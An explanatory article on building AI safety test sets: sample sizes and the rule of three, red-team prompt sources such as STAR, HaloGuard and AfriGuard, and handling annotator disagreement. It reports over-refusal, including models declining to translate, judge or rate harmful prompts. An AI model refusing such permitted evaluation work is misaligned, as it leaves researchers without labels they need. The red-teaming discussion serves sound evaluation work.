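AILuminate follows a smaller plan of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues describe two types of user for each of the 12 hazards, and pairing each hazard with each user type gives 24 cells. If each hazard's 1,000 official prompts are divided evenly, each cell has 500. Version 1.0 began with English, and adding the planned French, Chinese and Hindi would raise the number of cells to 96. MLCommons commissioned the prompts from outside suppliers. It keeps the official set hidden because developers could otherwise train a model to pass it, and gives them a separate practice set.

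### What a clean result shows

Even if the chatbot answers all 100 prompts in one cell without a violation, its true violation rate could be well above zero. If the rate were 3%, each answer would have a 97% chance of passing, and all 100 would pass with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%.

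The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* prompts with no violations, the upper limit on the true violation rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, which are comparable to the cells in a sampling plan.

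| Prompts in a cell, no violations | Upper limit on the cell's true rate | Prompts for 180 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 18,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 54,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 540,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,400,000 |

Even if all 18,000 prompts pass, one cell could have a much higher violation rate than the average. The upper limit on the average rate across the cells would be about 0.017%, but a chatbot that broke the rules on 3% of prompts in one cell and never in any other would have that same average. Some cells will also show no violations by chance. If every cell had a true rate of 3%, about nine of the 180 would still show none.

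Few developers can collect 3,000 prompts for every cell. They could instead collect 200 per cell, which gives 3,000 per hazard and 36,000 in all. A clean result would then put each hazard's average rate below 0.1%, but each cell's rate only below 1.5%. Developers can use the rest of their budget to collect more prompts for the cells with the most severe harms, where a rate of 1.5% would be alarming.

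Testing for very rare harms requires impractically large test sets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed eight widely used test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. None was large enough to show that a violation rate was below 0.1%, although seven were large enough to show that it was below 1%. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% violation rate, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

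Kaur suggests relying on other evidence for the rarest harms, such as a skilled red team's failure to find a fault. Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The red-team percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure the success rate against unsafe models by having the team test a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that developers often build such models, but almost none report how often the fault was found.

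### What the rule assumes about the prompts

The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent. Test sets often contain ten versions of one idea, and a model that handles the first version well will probably handle the other nine. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 100 prompts count as about 53 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 3% to nearly 6%. If the answers within each family were always the same, the 100 prompts would count as only ten, and the limit would be 26%.

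The rate the rule gives also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test designers partly intended this difference, since most people never ask for anything harmful. A 1% violation rate on the test therefore doesn't mean that 1% of conversations will contain a violation. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, and the rate among determined attackers could be higher.

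A third assumption is that the graders notice every violation. If they miss half, finding none in 100 prompts shows only that the true rate is probably below 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

Developers also need to say what they counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%. The share of bad responses is closer to what users experience, but readers can't work it out from the published figures.

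### How data makers choose what to test

Many test sets do not start from a plan. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or used public collections of prompts for red teaming. Twelve had created their own data and ten had reused existing sets. Some reused a set because little else was available, and others because they wanted results comparable with earlier papers that had used it.

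People who reuse a prompt set usually inherit its categories and gaps. Interviewees rarely questioned these categories, though several complained about repetition. One said that a popular set of more than 100 harmful actions was mostly rewordings of the same few. For the rule of three, such a set counts as far fewer prompts than it contains.

Those who chose for themselves often relied on their own sense of what mattered. One interviewee collected mostly requests about illegal acts, which he considered more serious and more straightforward than fake news about celebrities. Another, who was building a set about social stigmas, asked people for examples and read research papers, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people in the United States. That choice could easily exclude a stigma attached to caste.

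Interviewees often did not specify who was at risk. Most tested for harm to people in general, without considering children or older adults, and 19 of the 22 tested only single messages. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, though one said that judging instructions for making poison gas required a professional.

Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study offers little evidence about how large companies choose their prompts. It still matters to those companies because they often report results on public prompt sets made by people like the interviewees. A sampling plan with a column for "type of user" would at least force the makers of these sets to say who is at risk, though it would not remove their blind spots.

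### Four sources of prompts

| Source | Cost | Realism | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists or red teamers write them | High | Good for situations the writers know | Writers return to familiar subjects |
| Real conversations | Low to collect, high to sort and anonymise | Highest | Few rare harms; nothing from people who refuse consent or don't use the product |
| A language model generates them | Low | Often too tidy | Leaves out what the model doesn't know or refuses to write |
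| Machine translation, corrected by native speakers | Low to moderate | Wording can be natural, but the situations may be foreign | Misses harms with no counterpart in the original language |

Real conversations can show where the other sources are weak. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted four collections of conversations into 20 clusters by subject. One collection contained real conversations that users had flagged because the chatbot behaved badly, and the other three came from red teaming. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% or less of each red-teaming collection. Red teamers were mostly trying to elicit content such as hate speech or help with crimes, while many users flagged responses to ordinary requests for advice. Some of those responses may have been useless rather than harmful,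 but a developer who relied only on red teamers would have seen very few conversations of this kind.

Privacy limits how far developers can use such conversations. Removing a name is often not enough, because a message that mentions a small town, a job and an illness may still identify its writer. A developer can ask users for consent, but those with the most to hide will often refuse. A specialist can also write a new prompt about the same situation with different details, which protects the user but loses the original wording.

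Real conversations also contain too few examples of rare harms. If 500 in a million conversations contain a child's disclosure of abuse, as in the earlier example, a developer would have to search about 200,000 conversations to find 100 examples. Specialists who work with children could write 100 realistic examples in much less time.

Language models are the cheapest way to fill thousands of cells, and they spare people from writing disturbing material. But they tend to write in complete, polite sentences, unlike many real users. One interviewee used a model to cover more subjects and people to supply subtler prompts and unusual cases.

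A developer should collect harmful and harmless prompts from the same sources. If a model writes all the harmful prompts and real users write the harmless ones, a filter trained on them may learn to recognise the model's prose rather than harmful content.

### STAR and structured instructions

Google DeepMind's STAR, from 2024, was an early attempt to make human red teamers follow a sampling plan. A program filled in a template with random values for up to five settings: the rule the chatbot should break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The groups were defined by race, gender or both.

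In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues had 225 red teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. They assigned half of the attacks on a particular group to members of that group and half to other people. Members of the targeted group normally judged the results, but outsiders also judged some for comparison.

The instructions directed the red teamers effectively. About half of a sample of STAR's conversations fell into clusters about racism, gender bias or hatred of groups, compared with 15% and 7% in two earlier collections where red teamers had more freedom. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the earlier red teamers had tested different models with different goals. Attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team could not recruit enough of them.

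Members of the targeted group judged the chatbot's answers differently from outsiders, but their success at attacking it was not clearly different. They judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. Weidinger and colleagues give the figure for outsiders as 30% in their text but 38% or 39% in their tables, so the gap was probably six or seven points. The gap was larger for hate speech and too small to be reliable for stereotypes. Red teamers from the group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer with few recruits from a small group should therefore ask them to judge answers before asking them to write prompts.

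The plan also revealed a fault that separate tests for race and gender would have missed. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about any one race or gender overall, but it was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. Such detail takes a lot of work. STAR took 3,236 paid hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation, including the judging. At that pace, a plan with 18,000 conversations would take nearly 7,000 hours. The work was also limited to English and to people living in the United States.

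### Benign look-alikes and HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories

A chatbot that refuses every request will pass a test made up only of harmful prompts. To detect over-refusal, the developer also needs benign prompts that look like harmful ones, such as a question about how fire investigators recognise arson. A chatbot that wrongly refuses that question might still answer a request for a soup recipe. Collecting one look-alike for each harmful prompt doubles the plan from 18,000 prompts to 36,000.

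Look-alikes matter even more in training data, because a filter that has seen "arson" only in harmful examples will probably block the fire investigators.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a filter for users' prompts whose training data pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones. Its taxonomy has 46 policies, 29 for harmful subjects and 17 for ordinary ones such as education and creative writing, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as history, journalism, law or medicine. Language models then generated prompts for both sides, copying the length and tone of real prompts to sound less artificial.

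The finished collection has 1,259,451 prompts, an average of about 430 per subcategory. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary requests. The subcategories serve mainly as a checklist for generating data. The filter gives users only a verdict of safe or unsafe and a broad category.

At first, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the filter learned to treat any text in a non-Latin script as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts, for a total of 46 languages. Some imbalance remains because models refused to translate some harmful prompts. In the final collection, 45% of English prompts are harmful, compared with only 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A filter could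 learn from that difference to flag English prompts more readily.

Translation caused other faults that a developer who can't read the language would miss. One model refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt. More than a quarter of one provider's Yoruba output was repetition. An automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts that a manual review found accurate, so the developers switched it off for several African languages, where native speakers are now most needed to help with the remaining checks.

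### AfriGuard's categories and prompts for ten African languages

For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) involved native speakers from the start. Their dataset covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with an English version of every prompt. For the taxonomy, they drew on an existing benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two publications on AI safety in Africa. They also met with two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa.

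Most of the ten resulting categories, including violence, privacy and hate, would fit any general list. "Ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, came only from one of the African publications. "Systemic risks" covers large-scale damage to infrastructure, the economy or society. Two experts are very few for a continent of more than 50 countries, and none of the languages are from North Africa.

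The prompts changed more than the categories. For each country or group of countries, the researchers had xAI's Grok 3 invent about 500 situations based on local conditions. They chose Grok 3 because other models knew too little about recent events or refused to write about sensitive ones. In one situation, fraudsters pose as aid organisations helping refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. This would fall under fraud in a general list, but a developer in California would be unlikely to think of it.

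Three native speakers from the country rated each set of situations. They found nearly all of them plausible and authentic, except in Wolof, where about 15% failed on plausibility and about 15% on authenticity. Grok 3 then wrote two harmful and two harmless prompts in English for each situation. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations. For Goma, one harmful prompt is a request for a fraudulent fundraising email, and one harmless prompt is a question about how to register a charity there. These two are easy to tell apart. A question about how to recognise a fraudulent fundraising email would be harder to distinguish from the harmful prompt because it would share most of its words.

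Each language has about 1,000 test prompts, half of them harmful. If the harmful prompts were spread evenly over ten categories, each category would have about 50, so finding no violations in a category would show only that its violation rate is probably below 6%. The actual upper bound is somewhat higher because two harmful prompts share each situation.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score several models' responses from 0 to 100 for safety and for the quality of the language.

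| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The judge comes from the same family as the winning model and may favour it, but that would not explain why every model did worse in African languages than in English. Azime and colleagues chose this judge because it almost never refused to read the harmful prompts, whereas Claude Fable 5 declined to judge about 70% of the harmful prompts in African languages.

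Weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete. An ordinary count of violations would score these answers as safe, so a model's safety score could get worse as its Yoruba improved. The harmless prompts guard against this mistake, because a model that can't write Yoruba will fail those too.

Models were also poor at putting prompts in the right category, and even the best had an F1 below 0.6. They often did worst on systemic and ethical risks, which Azime and colleagues take as a reason to consult local experts. They may also have done worse because these two categories are vaguer than the others. A fraudulent appeal for refugees, for example, is a crime, but it also involves manipulation and deception.

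The method still leaves out anything Grok 3 did not generate, and native speakers who correct a translation are working from someone else's sentence. The *Pluralis* teams avoided part of this problem by starting from local hazards. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking native speakers to write a tenth of the prompts from scratch. If models fail much more often on those than on the translated ones, the translated set is too easy.

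## Labelling the data when annotators disagree

Developers need labels showing which of the prompts and responses they have collected break the rules. They train filters on these labels, and testers use them to count violations. Annotators often disagree about the right label, and a developer that treats every disagreement as a mistake may discard the judgement of the people a response would hurt.

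### Turning a definition into a guideline

An annotator who has only a definition must make several decisions at once. A good guideline splits these decisions into questions in a fixed order, so that when two annotators disagree, the developer can find the question they answered differently. The made-up guideline below applies the earlier definition of hate speech. A user has told a chatbot that Roma people are thieves, and the annotator judges the chatbot's reply.

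| Question | No: mark the reply safe and stop | Yes: go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaving aside what the user wrote, does the reply demean anyone? | "That's a prejudice, and I don't share it." | "Pickpockets are scum." |
| 2. Does it demean them for a listed characteristic, such as ethnicity? | "Pickpockets are scum." | "The Nazis called Roma 'asocial'." |
| 3. Does the reply endorse the insult? | "The Nazis called Roma 'asocial' to justify murdering them." | "The Nazis were right to call Roma 'asocial'." |

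A reply is a violation if the annotator answers yes to all three questions. An annotator who can't answer one of them marks the reply "unsure" and records which question caused the doubt. Someone who doesn't recognise a slur can then pass the item to someone who does. A developer that counts "unsure" as "safe" loses this information.

Annotators also need a way to report that a rule is wrong. They could apply it as written, tick a box marked "wrong result" and explain why. Without the box, some annotators will follow a rule they think is bad while others quietly ignore it, and the developer won't be able to tell them apart.

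Parrish and colleagues used a similar sequence for their tests in several Asian countries. They first removed incoherent responses. Annotators then completed a quality checklist, judged safety and finally judged cultural fit. They could answer "unsure" about safety and had written standards to consult in borderline cases.

Developers should test a guideline on a small sample before the main labelling begins. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a trial on about 50 items, which the researchers used to find missing rules, answer annotators' questions and revise the guideline. Five people then labelled each item in the main set. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, and the paper takes this as a sign that vague rules were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. This is weak evidence, because five people picking at random from the five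 available labels would all differ on only about 4% of items, and a vague rule that split annotators between two labels would never produce five different ones.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 responses, and each marks ten of them unsafe.

| | B marks unsafe | B marks safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A marks safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
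| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 responses, or 90%. But they would often agree even if each had picked ten responses at random. Both would mark a given response unsafe with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expected agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 percentage points they achieved:

> kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

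A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Raw agreement looks high for rare harms because the annotators agree on the many obviously harmless responses. In each row below, they agree on 90 of 100 responses.

| Responses each annotator marks unsafe | Marked unsafe by both | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
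| 50 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the annotators never agree that a response is unsafe, yet a report could truthfully give their agreement as 90%.

Kappa depends on how common the harm is, so a lower kappa for child abuse than for insults doesn't prove that the guideline on child abuse is worse. It is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 responses, a kappa of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Developers should therefore publish the counts as well. In the first example, the counts show that 15 responses were marked unsafe by at least one annotator, but only five by both. No agreement statistic can show that the labels are right, because annotators who make the same mistake, such as marking every quoted slur as hate, still agree.

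Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, used it to find faulty definitions. Over nine rounds, volunteers from their working group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. A program calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of who had chosen what. The group used these results and the annotators' comments to revise the definitions. Only members of the group took part, which Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. People who discuss the same definitions every fortnight may learn what their colleagues mean by them, so their agreement could rise without the wording becoming clearer to a newcomer.

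### Carelessness, vague rules and real differences

A low kappa shows that annotators disagree but not why. If some are careless or have misunderstood the task, the developer should retrain them or discard their labels. If the guideline is vague, the developer should rewrite it. If the annotators understand the guideline but differ about what is harmful, the developer has to decide whose judgement to follow.

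One dataset has helped researchers separate these causes. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, but *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A "yes" to any question marked the reply as unsafe.

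Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These are better reasons to remove raters than disagreement with the majority, which may mean they know more. A developer can also show annotators a few items twice, because someone who contradicts their own earlier label is probably guessing. But even a reasonable filter can change the racial makeup of the pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed six of 29 Black raters, five of 30 White raters and none of 22 Latino raters.

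Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the other causes in the same data. The team, most of whom work at Apple, listed factual features of a conversation, such as "the model changes the subject", and had a language model mark which features each conversation contained. For each rater, they then found simple combinations of features that predicted an "unsafe" label, and compared these with the combinations that predicted the experts' labels. They found three patterns:

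- Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something hateful, even when the chatbot had answered safely. They had misunderstood what they were supposed to judge.
- Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging the user. The experts had marked such replies safe, but the policy did not say whether changing the subject was enough.
- Some raters objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the policy also did not cover.

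Question 1 in the Roma guideline is meant to prevent the first mistake. The other two patterns require new rules, and writing them is partly a value judgement. If the developer adds the rule "changing the subject is safe", kappa will probably rise because annotators will follow it, but those who thought the chatbot should have objected may still think so.

The method spares annotators from explaining every label, but its results are approximate. When Oesterling and colleagues tested it on labels from five language models, it correctly predicted 71% to 83% of them. Some of the rules it finds for human raters may also be due to chance, because there are hundreds of possible features and only 350 conversations.

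Clearer rules can remove some doubts about how to label a text, but not those that arise because the text itself is ambiguous. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) draws this distinction for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In safety work, "he'll get what he deserves" could be a threat or a prediction about a court case, so the right label may be "unsure".

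### How much groups differ

In the DICES data, the experts' label differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. The company's policy covered matters such as endorsing brands, which ordinary people may not think of as unsafe, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the crowd overlooked serious harm.

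The study also compared agreement within ethnic groups, and the result depended on the statistic. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a chance-corrected measure, but White raters had the highest share choosing the most popular answer. As in the kappa example, a group can score well on the second measure by choosing one label most of the time.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study with clearer effect sizes. Its dataset, DIVE, contains ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities (for example, Black women aged 18 to 27). Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, and each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups. Overall reliability, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. The researchers chose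 these images because they had divided trained raters, so people would probably agree more about ordinary ones.

| Comparison | Chance that the first rater gives the higher score for "harmful to me" | The same for "harmful to others" |
|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | 55% | 52% |
| A Black rater and a White rater | 57% | 53% |
| A rater aged 18 to 27 and one aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are small, since two groups with the same views would score 50%. They shrink further when raters estimate how others would feel, perhaps because everyone then pictures the same typical person. Guidelines that have annotators judge what "a reasonable person" would find harmful may therefore hide differences that would appear if annotators gave their own reactions.

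The differences were larger for some combinations of characteristics. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall but about 1.4 for the youngest Black raters. Most combinations of age and gender showed no clear effect.

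Groups may also use a scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) analysed the DIVE ratings with two tests. One measured whether trained raters were more likely to have called an image unsafe with each step up a group's scale. The other measured how well the group's scores separated unsafe images from safe ones. East Asian and Latino groups did worst on the first test but about as well as others on the second. They could tell unsafe images from safe ones, but a 3 from them didn't reliably mean something worse than a 1, which a developer would miss by averaging everyone's scores.

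Mishra and colleagues then used the rest of the crowd as the standard instead of the trained raters, and Black groups now did worst on both tests. A group can therefore look like good or poor raters depending on whose judgement the developer treats as correct. The paper warns against using these measures to exclude groups.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' personal characteristics explained little of the variation in how harmful they judged prompts to be. The study had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Most of the prompts were borderline, such as a request for the objects that academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included.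 Experience of abuse online was among the strongest predictors of a higher rating. Race did not predict ratings on its own, though it slightly affected how much weight people gave to harm to children.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A 57% chance is also a weak effect, and nearly half the images in DIVE concerned bias, where a rater's ethnicity is more likely to matter than on a subject such as drugs. Li and colleagues had only 100 raters, so few came from any one minority. Group differences matter most for items that concern a particular group, and averaging over all items can make these differences look negligible.

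### How three votes to two can erase a judgement

A chatbot helping an Indian office manager jokes that an applicant's surname suggests he would rather clean the toilets. Two of five annotators recognise the surname as Dalit, from the bottom of the caste system, and mark the joke unsafe. The other three see only a weak joke about a name and mark it safe. If the developer keeps only the majority label, a filter trained on it will learn that such jokes are acceptable.

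Adding annotators from the same pool makes this worse. Suppose 80% of Dalits but only 20% of other people would mark the joke unsafe, and Dalits make up 10% of the annotators. A randomly chosen annotator then has a 26% chance of marking it unsafe. A panel of five would reach an "unsafe" majority about 11% of the time, and a panel of 25 less than 1%. A panel of five Dalits would do so 94% of the time.

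Rastogi and colleagues simulated such panels with real ratings. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that only the group's panel was likely to flag. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, the count was between 24 and 28 of the 450 images about bias, or about 6%. An ordinary panel would probably have passed all of these images.

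Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons to listen to the targeted group. Its members would suffer the harm, and they are likely to know more about it. The second reason applies strongly to the surname joke, because the three annotators who passed it didn't know a relevant fact. Some of them would probably change their votes if they could read the other two annotators' reasons. Discussion is less likely to help when all the annotators know the facts but some care less about the harm.

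### Alternatives to majority voting

Each remedy treats the same five votes differently.

| Remedy | Result for the surname joke | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the labels | 40% unsafe | Somebody still has to decide what to do at 40% |
| Set a threshold for the targeted group | Unsafe, because both Dalit annotators say so | Two people are a very small sample |
| Ask a specialist | Probably unsafe, if the specialist studies caste | Specialists disagree too |
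| Give double weight to people who have suffered caste abuse | Unsafe, by 4 to 3 if both Dalit annotators have | The choice of weight is arbitrary |

Every developer should keep all the labels, because doing so takes almost no extra work and makes the other remedies possible later. Developers should also record who gave each label. If 40% of annotators label an output harmful, opinion could be divided within every group, or one group could have unanimously labelled it harmful while the others did not.

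A threshold for each group protects minorities, but a developer that blocks whatever any group flags will block too much. If each of five groups wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and they make their mistakes independently, the developer will block about 23% of harmless responses. It is better to apply only the threshold of the group that a response is about.

Annotators with specialist knowledge may still disagree about what it implies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. Despite a shared scoring guide, their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 often treated as the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their average scores on one five-point scale differed by as much as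 1.69 points. On one measure, they agreed less than chance would predict.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person talking, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture. If the first rates a response 1 and the second rates it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view, and a chatbot trained on such averages may be good at neither safety nor keeping the person talking. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession would divide, and they saw only single messages without a patient's history. The study does show that replacing crowd annotators with experts doesn't necessarily produce one right answer.

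Weighting by exposure has some support. Fleisig and colleagues predicted individual people's ratings of offensive comments on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 when the model used only the text, 0.79 when it also used either demographic details or answers about people's online lives, such as whether they had been targets of abuse, and 0.69 when it used both. Questions about experience are also less intrusive than questions about sexuality or religion. A developer can use the answers to predict who will object, but not to decide how much an objection should count.

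A developer can make explicit whose judgments count by selecting a jury. In *Jury Learning* (2022), participants chose which kinds of people should judge online comments, and a model predicted how such jurors would vote. Most participants wanted a diverse jury and gave extra seats to groups that the comments targeted. The model predicted the chosen jurors' ratings with 41% less error than an ordinary model trained on combined labels. The choice of jury mattered most for the most divisive comments.

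Large panels are expensive. The DIVE raters earned $22.50 for about 50 images, or about 45 cents a rating. At that price, 25 ratings for each of 18,000 prompts would cost about $200,000, and five ratings each would cost about $40,000. A developer could start with five ratings per prompt and pay for 20 more only where those five disagree. If that happened for one prompt in five, the total would be about $73,000. But five annotators who all miss an insult will agree that it is harmless, so any item that concerns a particular group should go to some members of that group from the start.

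### Whether group averages stereotype individuals

Some researchers object that sorting annotators by group stereotypes them, which safety work is meant to prevent. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, point out that how the average woman behaves doesn't explain how a particular woman behaves. They added information about annotators' groups to models that predicted individual labels for toxic comments, and it made no significant difference.

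Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, repeated the test on five datasets, including DICES, with a total of 2,614 annotators. Giving a model annotators' age, gender, race and education helped it predict more labels from people whose labels it had been trained on, but hardly helped with new people. The model had mostly used unusual combinations of traits to identify individuals, and an ID number for each annotator worked much better. Identifying individuals may also explain part of the improvement that Fleisig and colleagues found, because few of their annotators shared the same set of answers.

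The objection holds against predicting a person's label from their race, since a White rater in the DIVE data will often find an image more harmful than a Black rater does. The objection is much weaker against recruiting people from different groups. A developer that invites Dalits to judge caste jokes doesn't have to assume what they will say. It only has to include some people who have faced such insults themselves and record the answers they give. It should invite several Dalits, so that nobody has to speak for a whole community, and let annotators decline to state their background, as the DICES raters could.

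### Models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for content filters by having a model propose a category and one of five severity levels for each item, with a reason. Human annotators corrected the proposals in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disputes. Each annotator's speed rose from about 25 items an hour to 90. The model and the humans agreed on 70% of prompts and 63% of responses, so the humans were not approving everything, but they may still have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves. A developer can check for this by hiding the model's proposal for a random tenth of the items.

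Models also disagree with one another. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label the same responses about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The models were small or are now old, but the result shows that a developer can change thousands of labels by switching to a different model.

A model can also be stricter than people. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human annotators rechecked 76 responses that a model had marked unsafe and 76 that it had marked safe. On average, they changed about 11% of the unsafe labels to safe and under 2% of the safe labels to unsafe. The smaller rate can matter more when harms are rare, because it applies to many more responses. If the model marks 100 of 1,000 responses unsafe and errs at these rates, about 11 of the 100 are safe, but about 15 of the other 900 are unsafe. Developers who recheck only the flagged responses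 would miss those 15.

Some developers hope to replace diverse annotators by instructing a model to answer as, say, a young Black woman. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model. The correlation between its ratings and those of the group it was imitating rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. A larger model might do better, but Orlikowski and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that demographic details alone are enough. A model's imitation of a group depends on its training data and methods, so it may repeat other people's assumptions about that group.

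Models predict a person's ratings better when they can learn from that person's other answers. In *PluriHarms*, GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a rater's scores and predicted the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. When it was given the raters' average scores instead, the error was about 25. A developer could use this method to predict more labels for each rater, but it would still have to recruit the raters. Some models also refuse to rate items. Claude Opus 4 declined about 15% of the time, and if a model refuses the worst items most often, the most important labels will be missing.

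### What the work does to annotators

Safety annotators read or look at disturbing material as part of their job. Abercrombie and colleagues note that large technology companies have exploited gig workers for such tasks. The researchers used volunteers for their own project, which avoids underpaying staff but would not work for a company that needs a million labels.

Raters' exposure varies greatly between projects. DICES raters typically spent two minutes on a conversation, so rating all 350 conversations would have taken about 12 hours. DIVE raters spent 37 minutes on average. They saw only the prompt at first and could choose to skip the image, and the researchers encouraged breaks and told them where to find psychological support. Both projects obtained consent first, and the DICES consent form explained that the conversations were adversarial.

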